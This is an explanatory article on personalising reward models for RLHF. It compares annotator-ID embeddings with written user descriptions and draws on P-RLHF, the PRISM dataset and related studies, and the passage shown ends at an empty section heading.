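# Conditioning Reward Models on Annotator Identity or on Written Descriptions of the User

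## What a reward model can be told about the person whose preference it predicts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well.

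An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user, but people differ in how long, formal or opinionated they like an answer to be. Researchers have therefore built reward models that also take in information about the user whose preference they predict. One approach supplies an annotator ID, an arbitrary label for one of the people (annotators, or raters) whose choices make up the training data. The model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for that person from their choices. The other approach supplies text, which can be demographics, a persona, a system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot) or a plain statement of what the person wants.

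### How comparisons become scores

Most training data for reward models come in pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert observes that people can reliably judge which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one, which is the main reason for collecting data this way. Some interfaces instead ask for ratings of single responses, which developers can turn into pairs by marking the higher-rated response as chosen and the lower-rated one as rejected.

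To get from pairs to scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

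P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of −2 gives 12%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

The scorer is usually a converted language model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They then train it on the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which gives a penalty for each pair in the data. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible.

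### What pooling does to a minority

Nothing in that loss refers to the person who made the choice. Suppose a system has written one long and one short answer to a prompt, and 100 raters compare them. Seventy pick the long answer and thirty the short one, and each of them would pick the same way again. A pooled model, which trains on everyone's choices with no information about who made them, receives 70 records pointing one way and 30 pointing the other. Write g for the gap r(long) − r(short). The total penalty is −70 ln σ(g) − 30 ln σ(−g), and it is smallest where σ(g) = 0.7, so that

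g = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The model gives the long answer the higher score, so it predicts that everyone will choose it. It is right about all 70 members of the majority and wrong about all 30 members of the minority. Recruiting more raters from the same population does not help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any pair in the training data, the pooled model's fitted probability equals the share of votes. It also proves that the fit is always worse for the smaller group, and that this fit worsens as the larger group grows. In the example, the prediction of 0.7 is 0.3 away from the majority's true probability of 1 and 0.7 away from the minority's true probability of 0. With a 90/10 split, the distances would be 0.1 and 0.9. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational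 Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes an even split, in which one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two responses about equally, which serves neither user.

In practice, a hundred people rarely judge the same pair of responses. The model instead averages preferences across pairs that are similar in properties such as length, which has an effect in the same direction.

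A 70/30 split in favour of the long answer has two possible causes. The raters may belong to two camps with firm and opposite tastes, or they may all be alike, each picking the long answer seven times in ten. The pooled data are identical in both cases, but only in the first is there anything to personalise. Telling the two apart requires several choices that can be traced to the same person.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this sort of information hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input. The annotator's identity is one of their cases. They proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule which, in this setting, scores each response by the average probability that it beats the alternatives. This score depends on how often people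 prefer a response, not on how much it matters to them. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most raters prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training steers the chatbot away from mentioning it. If, hypothetically, reading about the grant made a response 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 10 units more useful to the other 20%, mentioning it would raise average usefulness by 1.2 units per user, but the pooled model would still score that response below the alternative.

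Pooling preferences is reasonable where people largely agree, as Li and colleagues concede for factuality and safety. The case for personalising depends on the other topics and qualities, where people disagree consistently from one choice to the next.

### Adding the person to the input

The remedy changes very little of the machinery. Each training record gains one more entry, u, the information about the person who made the choice, and the score becomes r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt and y the response:

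P(A preferred to B | x, u) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)).

The loss is unchanged. In the 70/30 example, the gap can now be +3 when u indicates someone from the first camp and −3 when it indicates someone from the second, which gives the long answer probabilities of 95% and 5%. Because only gaps count, u matters only when it changes the gap between two responses. A rater's tendency to score everything generously would add the same amount to every response's reward, so it would cancel out.

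Many things can serve as u. Li and colleagues define it as an identifier together with optional text, such as demographics or a description of preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that uses a user's interaction history and stated criteria to write a persona and a scoring rubric before it scores anything. Past interactions can also go directly into the input, but a model may not use them well. When *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) added them to the input of standard reward models, the models performed worse than they did with no user information. Those models had been trained only on prompts and responses, so they had not learned to connect a person's history with the current question.

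### Format and source

The user information u can be a vector or text, and it can come from what the person chose or what the person said. All four combinations exist. Researchers often present the choice of u as one between IDs and descriptions, which conflates format with source.

| | Source: the person's choices | Source: the person's statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Format: vector** | A user embedding, the learned vector that an annotator ID points to | Survey answers entered as numbers, such as ratings of how important accuracy or creativity is |
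| **Format: text** | An inferred profile, which a language model writes from past choices or conversations | A self-written persona or system prompt, a preference statement, self-reported demographics |

The top right cell is the least familiar. For example, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) took people's answers about the importance of seven qualities of AI responses and entered them as numbers into a model that predicts ratings. Demographics fit the table a little awkwardly. People report their own age and country, so the source is a statement, but the model has to infer a preference from what they say about who they are.

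Comparing an ID embedding with a self-written persona changes both the format of the information, from vector to text, and its source, from the person's choices to their own statements. If the embedding predicts better, choices may carry more information than statements, or a vector may hold information that a paragraph of prose cannot. Comparing the embedding with a text profile inferred from the same choices tests the effect of format, since the source stays the same. The effect of source can then be tested by comparing the inferred profile with the self-written persona, since both are text. Many systems, including *P-GenRM*, mix sources, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

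The two sources correspond to an old distinction in economics and psychology between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices or ratings show they favour. Someone may write that they like brief answers and then rate the longer answer higher in four comparisons out of five. They may have misjudged their own taste, the short answers may have been worse, or length may have made the longer answers seem more thorough than they were. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, a criticism that Lambert lists among the weak points in the theory behind RLHF.

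The standard test of a personalised reward model checks whether it picks the response that the person picked, which measures revealed preference. A statement that accurately records what someone wants on reflection will therefore count as uninformative if it doesn't match their choices.

### The PRISM dataset

Comparing the cells of the table fairly requires choices and statements from the same people, and few datasets have both. Most work in this area relies on PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The sample includes groups of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity.

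Participants first filled in a survey. They gave their demographics and their experience with language models, and wrote a short description of their values. They also rated on a slider how important it was to them that an AI's responses had qualities such as being factual, creative or safe. Finally, they each wrote a system string, the text of a system prompt, in response to a question that began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave".

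Participants were then asked to have six conversations each with language models: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at each further turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the survey by a pseudonymous ID. Kirk and colleagues call these ratings "contextual preferences" rather than "revealed preferences", because economists use the second term for a set of assumptions that allow preferences to be inferred from choices. Most later work, including that of Chen and colleagues,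 still uses "revealed".

PRISM has data for every cell of the table. The ID and the ratings yield a user embedding, the ratings and conversations yield an inferred profile, the sliders yield a vector of statements, and the system string is already text. Participants completed the survey before they rated anything, so their statements cannot be after-the-fact explanations of their ratings. The emphasis on values and controversy also produces disagreement, and without disagreement a pooled model would do well enough. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues used the data to personalise language models with ID embeddings, with demographics, and with text profiles that combine both sources, which GPT-4o wrote from demographics, stated preferences and rated conversations.

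The statements in PRISM give limited information about each user. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read all the system strings and found an average length of 40 words, which they take as a sign that people wrote what was at the top of their minds. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some respondents meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. On the sliders, almost everyone rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100, so these ratings do little to distinguish one user from another. Answers varied more on whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, where the average was 54 with a wide spread.

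Each participant supplied few choices. Chen and colleagues found usable conversations for 1,396 participants, with a median of six each. Four rated answers to an opening prompt make six pairs, so six prompts can produce about 36 comparisons per person, but these overlap heavily and cover only six topics. Slider ratings are also noisy, and Kirk and colleagues warn that some participants may have rated a bad model highly because it was more fun to talk to. A user embedding learned from so little evidence is at a disadvantage, and its results can't be used to judge embeddings learned from a year of daily use.

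Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same pair of responses, which makes differences in taste hard to separate from differences in subject. The prompt also reveals something about its author. Kirk and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* that a model trained on pooled data can learn which preferences tend to go with which kinds of question, and this raises the baseline that any u has to beat.

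The responses come from 2023 models, which are well behind those in use today. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Most exceeded the limit, and the average was 89 words, still far shorter than many answers from current chatbots. This limited how much a preference for long or short answers could show in the ratings. The text is 99% English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people who do paid tasks online. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original participants returned two years later to judge newer models, some of which had been trained on the participants' earlier ratings.

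## Building a reward model that takes an annotator ID

An annotator ID such as "worker 7" carries no information until a model links it to that worker's choices. This takes four steps: keeping the IDs in the preference data, deciding how an ID enters the model, deciding what the users have in common, and training the model. Li and colleagues worked out each step in their Personalized-RLHF (P-RLHF) framework, which Kirk and colleagues later used in *PRISM-X*.

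### Keeping the IDs

Developers usually discard annotator IDs early, either by merging the raters' choices by majority vote or by storing only the pair and the winner. For each comparison, a personalised dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response, the rejected response and the annotator's ID. The ID can be any label, but it has to stay the same for each person throughout the dataset, because the model has no other way to link choices made by the same rater.

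Few datasets meet even this condition. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes the shortage of data with annotator information as a constraint on the field. Much of the P-RLHF work uses TL;DR, a dataset in which crowdworkers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and every comparison carries a worker ID. Li and colleagues trained on about 23,300 comparisons from the ten workers who had contributed the most, or about 2,300 per worker. All other workers appeared only in the test data, under the ID 0, which stands for "unknown".

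### A string in the prompt or a row in a table

The simplest way to use an ID is to put it before the prompt as text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token before its layers process them. *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (2025) explains that an ID string goes through the same steps. The model needs no new parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). However, the vectors for the string already have other uses. For example, the IDs 17 and 71 may consist of the same two digit tokens, which also occur in dates and prices.

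The choice of string used as the ID affects accuracy. In *UserIdentifier*, Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) trained models to classify film reviews written by 1,012 IMDB users into ten grades of sentiment. Accuracy was 45.1% without IDs, 50.1% with consecutive numbers, 47.4% with ten random digits, and 52.5% with ten tokens drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary. They attribute the difference between random digits and random tokens to overlap between users' strings, since each position can hold 10 digits but 47,400 tokens. Strings of 200 tokens left too little room for the reviews, and accuracy fell to 40.1%.

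Adding the annotator's ID to the input as text has worked less well in other studies. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, added the ID to the text in a hate-speech dataset with 819 annotators, and accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points in all six language models they tried. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, put the user ID before the prompt in a reward model. On data where users disagreed strongly, the model failed to learn individual preferences, and more training data did not help. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses the method because it saves computation, but warns that an ID in the input may not capture each annotator's nuances.

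Random strings may work better than ordinary IDs because they are easier to tell apart. The IMDB task also differs from reward modeling in that the IMDB users wrote the reviews that the model classified, whereas a rater judges text written by someone else.

The alternative to a string is an embedding table, a matrix with one row or block of rows per annotator. The ID is used only to look up a row, so its digits never reach the model. In P-RLHF, each row holds one or more soft tokens. A soft token is a vector the same size as an ordinary token's vector, but it corresponds to no word, so training can set it to any value. To score a response for worker 7, the model looks up row 7 and places its soft tokens before the vectors for the prompt and response. It then processes the whole sequence and produces a score from the last layer, as in any reward model. The rows start out without meaning, and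 training adjusts them together with the language model.

A separate trainable table can do worse than the model's ordinary token vectors. On the IMDB reviews, the table reached 48.9%, compared with 52.5% for the token vectors using the same random strings. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that sharing vectors with the text lets the model learn about users and language together. Even so, most later reward models have learned a vector for each user.

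The vector can also enter at the end of the model instead of the beginning. An ordinary reward model multiplies its last internal state, h(x, y), by a fixed set of weights to get the score. Li and colleagues describe a variant in which the user's own vector supplies those weights:

r(x, y, i) = e_i · h(x, y).

If one number in h measures length and another measures formality, then e_i records how much user i cares about each. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats a shared representation with personal weights as the standard model in the recent literature. This approach takes little compute, but it can only reweight features that h already contains, whereas soft tokens can change how the model processes the text.

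Simply adding e_i to h before a fixed set of weights would achieve nothing, because it would shift the scores of both responses equally.

### Earlier models of individual annotators

Researchers built annotator tables before personalised reward models existed, first for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where annotators often disagree about a label. Xu and Jurgens trace the shift from methods that treated disagreement as error around one true label to methods that model each annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) treats each annotator's labels as a separate task. Embeddings replaced this design in many systems because they work better when there are thousands of annotators who each supply few labels.

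*Jury Learning* (2022) best illustrates what an annotator ID can add. In its dataset, 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, and most annotators rated about 20 comments each. The model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's group memberships, such as gender and political affiliation. The user picks a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals, and the model predicts how each juror would rate a new comment.

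On comments that were not in the training data, a pooled model's predictions were off from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding demographic information reduced the error to 0.81, and then adding annotator IDs reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from the annotators' own past ratings.

Some annotators rate everything as more toxic than others do, and an embedding can reduce the error just by recording this habit. That part of the gain would disappear in a reward model that learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, because the habit affects both responses and cancels out. The same caution applies to the results of Deng and colleagues. Their annotator embeddings helped on tasks where individual differences matter, such as humour, and added less than 1% to the size of the models.

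### What the users share

If each user's vector were trained only on that user's choices, the vector for someone with twenty comparisons would be poor. P-RLHF therefore includes a user model, which is a rule for turning an ID into an embedding. Li and colleagues give three such rules, each based on an assumption about how people's tastes relate.

**One shared embedding.** Every user i has e_i = e. The ID has no effect, so this is a pooled model.

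**A shared embedding plus a personal offset.** Here

e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where e_0 is the generic embedding and o_i is a correction for user i. The generic part can hold what people have in common, such as a preference for accurate answers, and the offset holds the rest. An unknown user gets e_0 alone. The offsets have no direct connection with one another, so users learn from each other's choices only through e_0 and the weights of the language model.

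**A weighted mix of K shared vectors.** Here

e_i = V w_i,

where V contains K embeddings that all users share and w_i is a list of K weights for user i. Suppose that K is 2, and that one shared embedding leads to high scores for long answers and the other to high scores for short ones. A user with weights 0.9 and 0.1 would then be close to the first type. If every user had a single weight of 1 and the rest 0, the users would fall into K separate clusters, which is why Li and colleagues call this the cluster-based model. Unknown users have a list of weights of their own, w_0.

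The weighted mix resembles partial pooling in statistics, where each person has their own parameters, drawn from a common distribution. In work on older annotator models that Xu and Jurgens review, partial pooling gave the best balance between fitting individuals and generalising.

The two personalised designs differ greatly in size. Take the 1,500 participants in PRISM, ten soft tokens per user and a width of 4,096, which is the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned. One user's embedding then has 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers. Separate embeddings for everyone need

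1,500 × 40,960 = 61,440,000 numbers,

or about 61 million. With K = 10, the shared embeddings and the weights together need

10 × 40,960 + 1,500 × 10 = 424,600 numbers,

or about 425,000. (The generic user adds another 40,960 numbers to the first total and ten to the second.)

How much the model has to learn from each person matters more than storage, since 61 million is less than 1% of the language model's 8 billion parameters. A PRISM participant supplied only about 36 overlapping comparisons of answers to opening prompts, and a model with 40,960 free numbers to fit could easily memorise those choices. The weighted mix has only ten numbers to fit. Kirk and colleagues chose this mix, with ten soft tokens per user.

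Sharing vectors across users works less well for people with unusual tastes, because the vectors mostly reflect everyone else's preferences. Dong and colleagues tested a P-RLHF reward model on eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A separate reward model trained on that user's choices alone captured their preferences, but the P-RLHF model captured them only partly. Averaged over all users, though, P-RLHF was more accurate than separate models, by up to 6%.

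### The two-part loss

Training uses every comparison twice, once with the rater's true ID and once with the generic ID. Write g_i for the score gap between the chosen and the rejected response when the model receives the ID of rater i, and g_0 for the same gap when it receives the generic ID. The penalty for the comparison is

−α ln σ(g_i) − (1 − α) ln σ(g_0),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. With α = 1 only the true IDs count. With α = 0 only the generic ID counts, and the model learns nothing about individuals.

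In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 raters prefer the long answer and 30 prefer the short one. The part of the loss with true IDs pushes the gap in favour of the long answer up for the 70 and down for the 30. The part with the generic ID uses the same 100 choices without identifying the raters, so it pushes the gap for that ID towards the pooled model's 0.85. The trained system therefore contains both a personal model and a pooled one, which it can use for people who weren't in the training data.

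Without the second part, nothing would determine the generic embedding. In the offset design, adding any vector to e_0 and subtracting it from every offset would leave each e_i and the training loss unchanged, but it would change the scores for unknown users. In the weighted mix, the weights w_0 would not be trained. In an experiment with simulated raters, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on unknown users fluctuated wildly during training with α at 1 and was much steadier with α at 0.5.

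The generic part can also help with raters the model has seen. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues trained an offset model on the real choices of the ten TL;DR workers. It predicted 61.7% of those workers' held-out choices with α at 0.5 and 58.6% with α at 1, compared with 60.3% for a pooled model. They attribute this to regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting quirks in one person's data. With simulated raters, α = 1 did slightly better on seen users, at 93.5% against 91.0%, because simulated choices contain no quirks and the model needed less regularisation.

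### Explicit and implicit rewards

The first version of the P-RLHF paper trains an explicit reward model of the kind described so far. It also trains a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model (the "policy") directly on the comparisons. The later version focuses on this personalised DPO (P-DPO) and moves the explicit reward model to an appendix.

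A policy trained with DPO still contains a reward, but an implicit one. For user i it is

r(x, y, i) = β ln [π(y | x, i) / π_start(y | x)],

where π(y | x, i) is the probability that the trained model writes response y for that user, π_start is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. With β = 0.5, a response that has become 7.4 times as probable for user i has a reward of 1. These scores can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the two-part loss carries over unchanged, and researchers can test a P-DPO model by checking whether it scores the chosen response higher. The method's results are therefore evidence about ID-based rewards, although most of them come from a model whose main job is to write.

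On real choices, the two kinds of reward gave similar and small gains. The best explicit model, the offset model with α at 0.5, beat the pooled model by 1.4 points on both the ten seen workers and the unseen workers. P-DPO gained about 0.9 points on seen workers and 1.0 on unseen workers. The explicit model with a mix of five shared vectors scored 59.7% on seen workers, slightly below the pooled model. These differences are weak evidence, because the test had 4,921 comparisons from seen workers, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 points. The model had no IDs for unseen workers, so the gain on them must come from a better generic embedding or from chance.

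### Two experiments with simulated raters

Much larger gains appear in two controlled experiments in the later version, both of which use simulated preferences.

In the summarisation experiment, Li and colleagues kept the Reddit posts, the pairs of summaries and the IDs of the ten busiest workers, but replaced the workers' choices with simulated ones. Seven workers, who supplied 71% of the training comparisons, always preferred the longer summary, and the other three always preferred the shorter one. The table shows how often each model gave the higher implicit reward to the summary that the simulated worker preferred.

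| Raters | Pooled DPO | P-DPO, offsets | P-DPO, mix of five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who prefer longer summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Three who prefer shorter summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Raters absent from training | 55.4% | 55.3% | 54.6% |

The pooled model's first two figures add up to almost exactly 100% because the groups have opposite tastes and the model ranks summaries the same way for everyone. Adding IDs removed this conflict but didn't help with raters absent from training. For those raters, all three models were less accurate than a rule that always picks the longer summary, which would have been right 64% of the time.

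Several design changes had modest effects. Using one soft token per user instead of ten lowered accuracy on the seen raters from 91% to 89%, as did leaving e_0 out of the personal embeddings. With 40 workers instead of ten, the offset model reached 93%. But reducing the mix from five shared vectors to two lowered accuracy to 73%, and to about 51% for the raters who preferred short summaries. Two vectors should be enough to represent two tastes, so the model may have failed to find the right ones during training. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater flexibility of having more shared vectors.

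When the trained model wrote summaries itself, it produced empty outputs, the shortest possible, for the three workers whose simulated rule was to always prefer shorter text. This shows that the embeddings carried the preference. It also shows how far the simulation is from human taste, since people who like brief summaries still want them to say something.

The other experiment used six preference profiles from a dataset called Personalized Soups (P-SOUPS). The profiles form three pairs of opposites:

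- answers that an elementary school pupil could follow, or that only a PhD student in the field could;
- concise answers, or very informative ones;
- friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones.

GPT-4 compared pairs of responses according to each profile, producing between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons per profile. Li and colleagues gave each profile a user ID and trained a P-DPO model on 90% of the comparisons, using the IDs but not the written profiles. When GPT-4 judged the answers, P-DPO won about 91% of the time against a model with ordinary preference training and about 70% of the time against a model with the preference written in its prompt.

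The 91% is due as much to the weak baseline as to the IDs. The profiles contradict one another in pairs, so ordinary training received conflicting labels and could learn little from them. The 70% is more interesting because it compares an ID with a description. GPT-4 made its choices by following the written profile, so the stated preference and the choices agree by construction, which is seldom true of people. The two models differed in how much evidence they had. The ID model had learned from about 7,400 examples of what "concise" meant in practice, while the other model had one sentence. GPT-4 also supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the ID model was judged by the same model whose choices it had been trained on.

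### Why simulated raters favour IDs

An annotator's embedding starts with no information about them, so the model has to learn it entirely from their choices. A model that reads the word "concise" in a written description can immediately use what it learned about that word from ordinary text. This advantage disappears with thousands of comparisons per person, and both experiments had that many, with about 2,300 per worker in one and about 8,000 per profile in the other.

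The simulated raters were also simple, since each applied a single rule to every item. The embedding only had to record which of two or six rules a rater used. A real person may want brevity for a recipe and detail for a medical question, and the model would need that person's choices on many kinds of prompt to learn this.

People also answer inconsistently. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators did so about 25% of the time. If the answers are yes or no, and each one departs from the person's usual view with probability p, then two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 25% when p is about 15%. Even a perfect model of such a person would predict only 85% of their choices, compared with 100% for a simulated rater. One comparison is enough to identify a simulated rater who always prefers long summaries, but a model needs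 several from a real rater to tell whether a choice reflects their usual preference.

In an independent check, Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, on simulated users built from existing reward models, and on the real choices of five TL;DR workers. The P-RLHF reward model was the most accurate on all three datasets. Its advantage was large on P-SOUPS, where the users disagreed about every pair, but nearly all methods performed about equally on the real choices. Human inconsistency may explain this, but the five workers also agreed with one another far more than the P-SOUPS users did. A majority vote matched each worker's choices 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalise. PRISM contains more disagreement, but when Kirk and colleagues had PRISM participants judge a P-DPO model, the model's margin over pooled training was also small.

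### Later designs

A table has no row for a new user, and most later work tries to remove this limit. Some methods keep the shared vectors and fit only a few weights for each new user. Others drop the table and compute the user's vector from a sample of their choices.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced a well-known method of the latter kind, usually called VPL. An encoder network reads a set of comparisons from one person and produces a probability distribution over vectors that might describe their taste. The reward model then scores responses using a vector drawn from that distribution. The training data still needs some form of ID to show which comparisons came from the same person, but the reward model never receives it. The model of Lee and colleagues works similarly. It splits each user's comparisons into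 a reference set, from which it infers the preference, and a target set, which it has to predict.

Like ID embeddings, these methods represent each annotator as a vector learned from choices, but the model obtains the vector differently. The flexibility may reduce accuracy for people already in the data. Dong and colleagues found that VPL was less accurate than the P-RLHF reward model on seen users.

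Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 system in which one network produces a small set of weight changes (an adapter) for each annotator, rather than just a vector. The system therefore does not have to store an embedding for every annotator.

Some researchers have replaced the lookup with a representation computed from the user's writing. PAL, a method from 2024, represents each user as a mixture of typical preferences and stores the mixture weights in a table. To evaluate PAL on new users, *Personalized RewardBench* replaced the table with a network that predicts the weights from the user's five most recent posts, so the reward model still receives numbers rather than text.

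## Building a reward model that reads a description of the user

The reward model takes the description as text, like the prompt. It doesn't need a table with a row for each user, so a developer can describe someone who has never rated a response. The model can already interpret words like "concise", but it still has to determine which of two responses fits them better, and many reward models give these words too little weight.

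### Kinds of description

Five kinds of text are in common use.

| Kind of text | Source | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Statement | "Woman, 34, nurse, lives in Leeds" | Whether any of this bears on the responses |
| Self-written system prompt | Statement | "Be polite and stick to the facts" | How a general rule applies to this prompt |
| Ratings of qualities | Statement | "Factuality 98, creativity 9" | Which response is more factual in this person's sense |
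| Description of the present task | Statement | "This is for a school nutrition project" | What the task requires of a response |
| Inferred profile | Choices or conversations | "Prefers detailed, balanced answers" | Whether the past pattern holds for this prompt |

*P-GenRM* describes a small trial that added PRISM's texts to the prompt of a language model acting as judge. Each kind of text on its own raised the judge's accuracy by only one or two points.

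A description of a user may stay true for months or only for a single request. *P-GenRM* gives the example of a user who wants brevity while driving and more expressive answers at leisure. If a system stores "likes short answers" after the drive, it will misjudge what the same user wants when relaxing that evening. A description of the present task avoids this mistake, but someone has to supply a new one for each request.

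Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put this trade-off into a formula. Their approach, context-aware preference modelling, splits the problem into finding the context and predicting the preference given that context. "Context" here covers any text that settles what the prompt leaves open, from a user profile to a single criterion. Let g(c) be the true score gap between two responses when c is the right description, and let ĝ(c) be the model's estimate of it. If the model works from a guessed description c′ instead, then

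|g(c) − ĝ(c′)| ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(c′)|.

The total error is at most the model's error with the right description plus the change in its estimate caused by using the wrong one. Suppose the true gap is 3, and the model estimates 2 from the right description and −1 from the guessed one. The total error is then 4, of which 1 comes from poor prediction and 3 from the wrong description.

A more specific description of the user makes their preferences easier to predict but is itself harder to guess. At the extreme, the description "the preferred response is B" leaves nothing to predict, but guessing it is as hard as predicting the preference with no description. Accuracy rose with specificity for a reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained to read context. The model was right 98.5% of the time when given a one-sentence criterion written for the prompt, 96.2% when given a short scenario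 that only implied the criterion, and about 80% when given one user profile for all prompts.

They also tested guessed context on 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Their model agreed with 77.2% of the choices without context and 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a criterion from the prompt and the two responses. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the person chose, but this is an upper limit because the criterion then partly reveals the answer. Context that applies to a single request is therefore useful mainly when the user states it.

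### How the text enters the model

For a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, the developer puts the description, the conversation and the response into a template. Pitis and colleagues use a template with an instruction to continue the conversation so that a reasonable evaluator would score it highly given the context. The model then scores each response as usual. Because the model's layers combine the description with the response, the word "concise" in the description can raise a short answer's score and lower a long one's, which changes the gap between the two scores.

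A generative reward model instead gives its verdict in the text it writes. The simplest version is an ordinary chat model instructed to rate a response in light of the description. Pitis and colleagues asked Llama 3 for a rating from 1 to 7 and averaged the seven possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This yields fine-grained scores without any written reasoning. They could get only whole-number ratings from GPT-4 Turbo, so they had to break ties at random.

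The model in *P-GenRM* first writes a persona and weighted criteria, then scores each response against them. A developer can read the persona and see where a judgement went wrong, but each judgement requires much more computation.

A developer can prompt an existing model with the description or train a model on records that each contain a description, a prompt and a pair of responses. A prompted model mostly takes the words at face value. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask for brief answers choose the longer answer anyway. A prompted model that favours the short answer will be right 40% of the time. Training on those people's choices pushes the gap towards

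ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of the longer answer, and the model learns that "brief" is a poor guide to what such people choose. It can learn this only from real choices. Much of the training data in this area comes from language models that picked responses by following the description, and such data teach a model to take the words more literally.

Training on choices also teaches a model what people generally prefer, which can matter more than the description. On a filtered version of PRISM, *P-GenRM* reports that Llama 3.1 8B was 52.0% accurate when prompted without user information and 58.3% accurate when instructed to infer a persona and a scoring scheme. A pooled reward model trained from the same base reached 63.3% without any user information.

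### When the model ignores the description

The most common failure is that the score hardly changes when the description does. Pitis and colleagues tested for this with obvious instructions, including one that said the user was looking for bad examples and that poor responses should receive higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction should agree with far fewer than 50% of the original labels. On Preference Bench, a set of comparisons that come with written criteria, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of the labels. GPT-4 Turbo did better, at 30.9%.

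The ordinary training loss explains much of this. In most preference data one response is simply better, and nearly any user would choose it. Suppose that the better response wins 95 comparisons in 100 and that the description accounts for the other five. A model that ignores the description can set σ(g) to 0.95, which gives an average penalty of

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20.

Using the description perfectly would lower the loss by at most that 0.20 per comparison, and the reduction would come from rare cases spread over many different descriptions. The model therefore learns to judge general quality long before it learns to take the user into account.

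A high score on a test set with the same flaw shows little about whether a model uses descriptions. On Preference Bench, for example, a reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 89.4% without the criteria and 91.5% with them.

### Pairs whose order reverses

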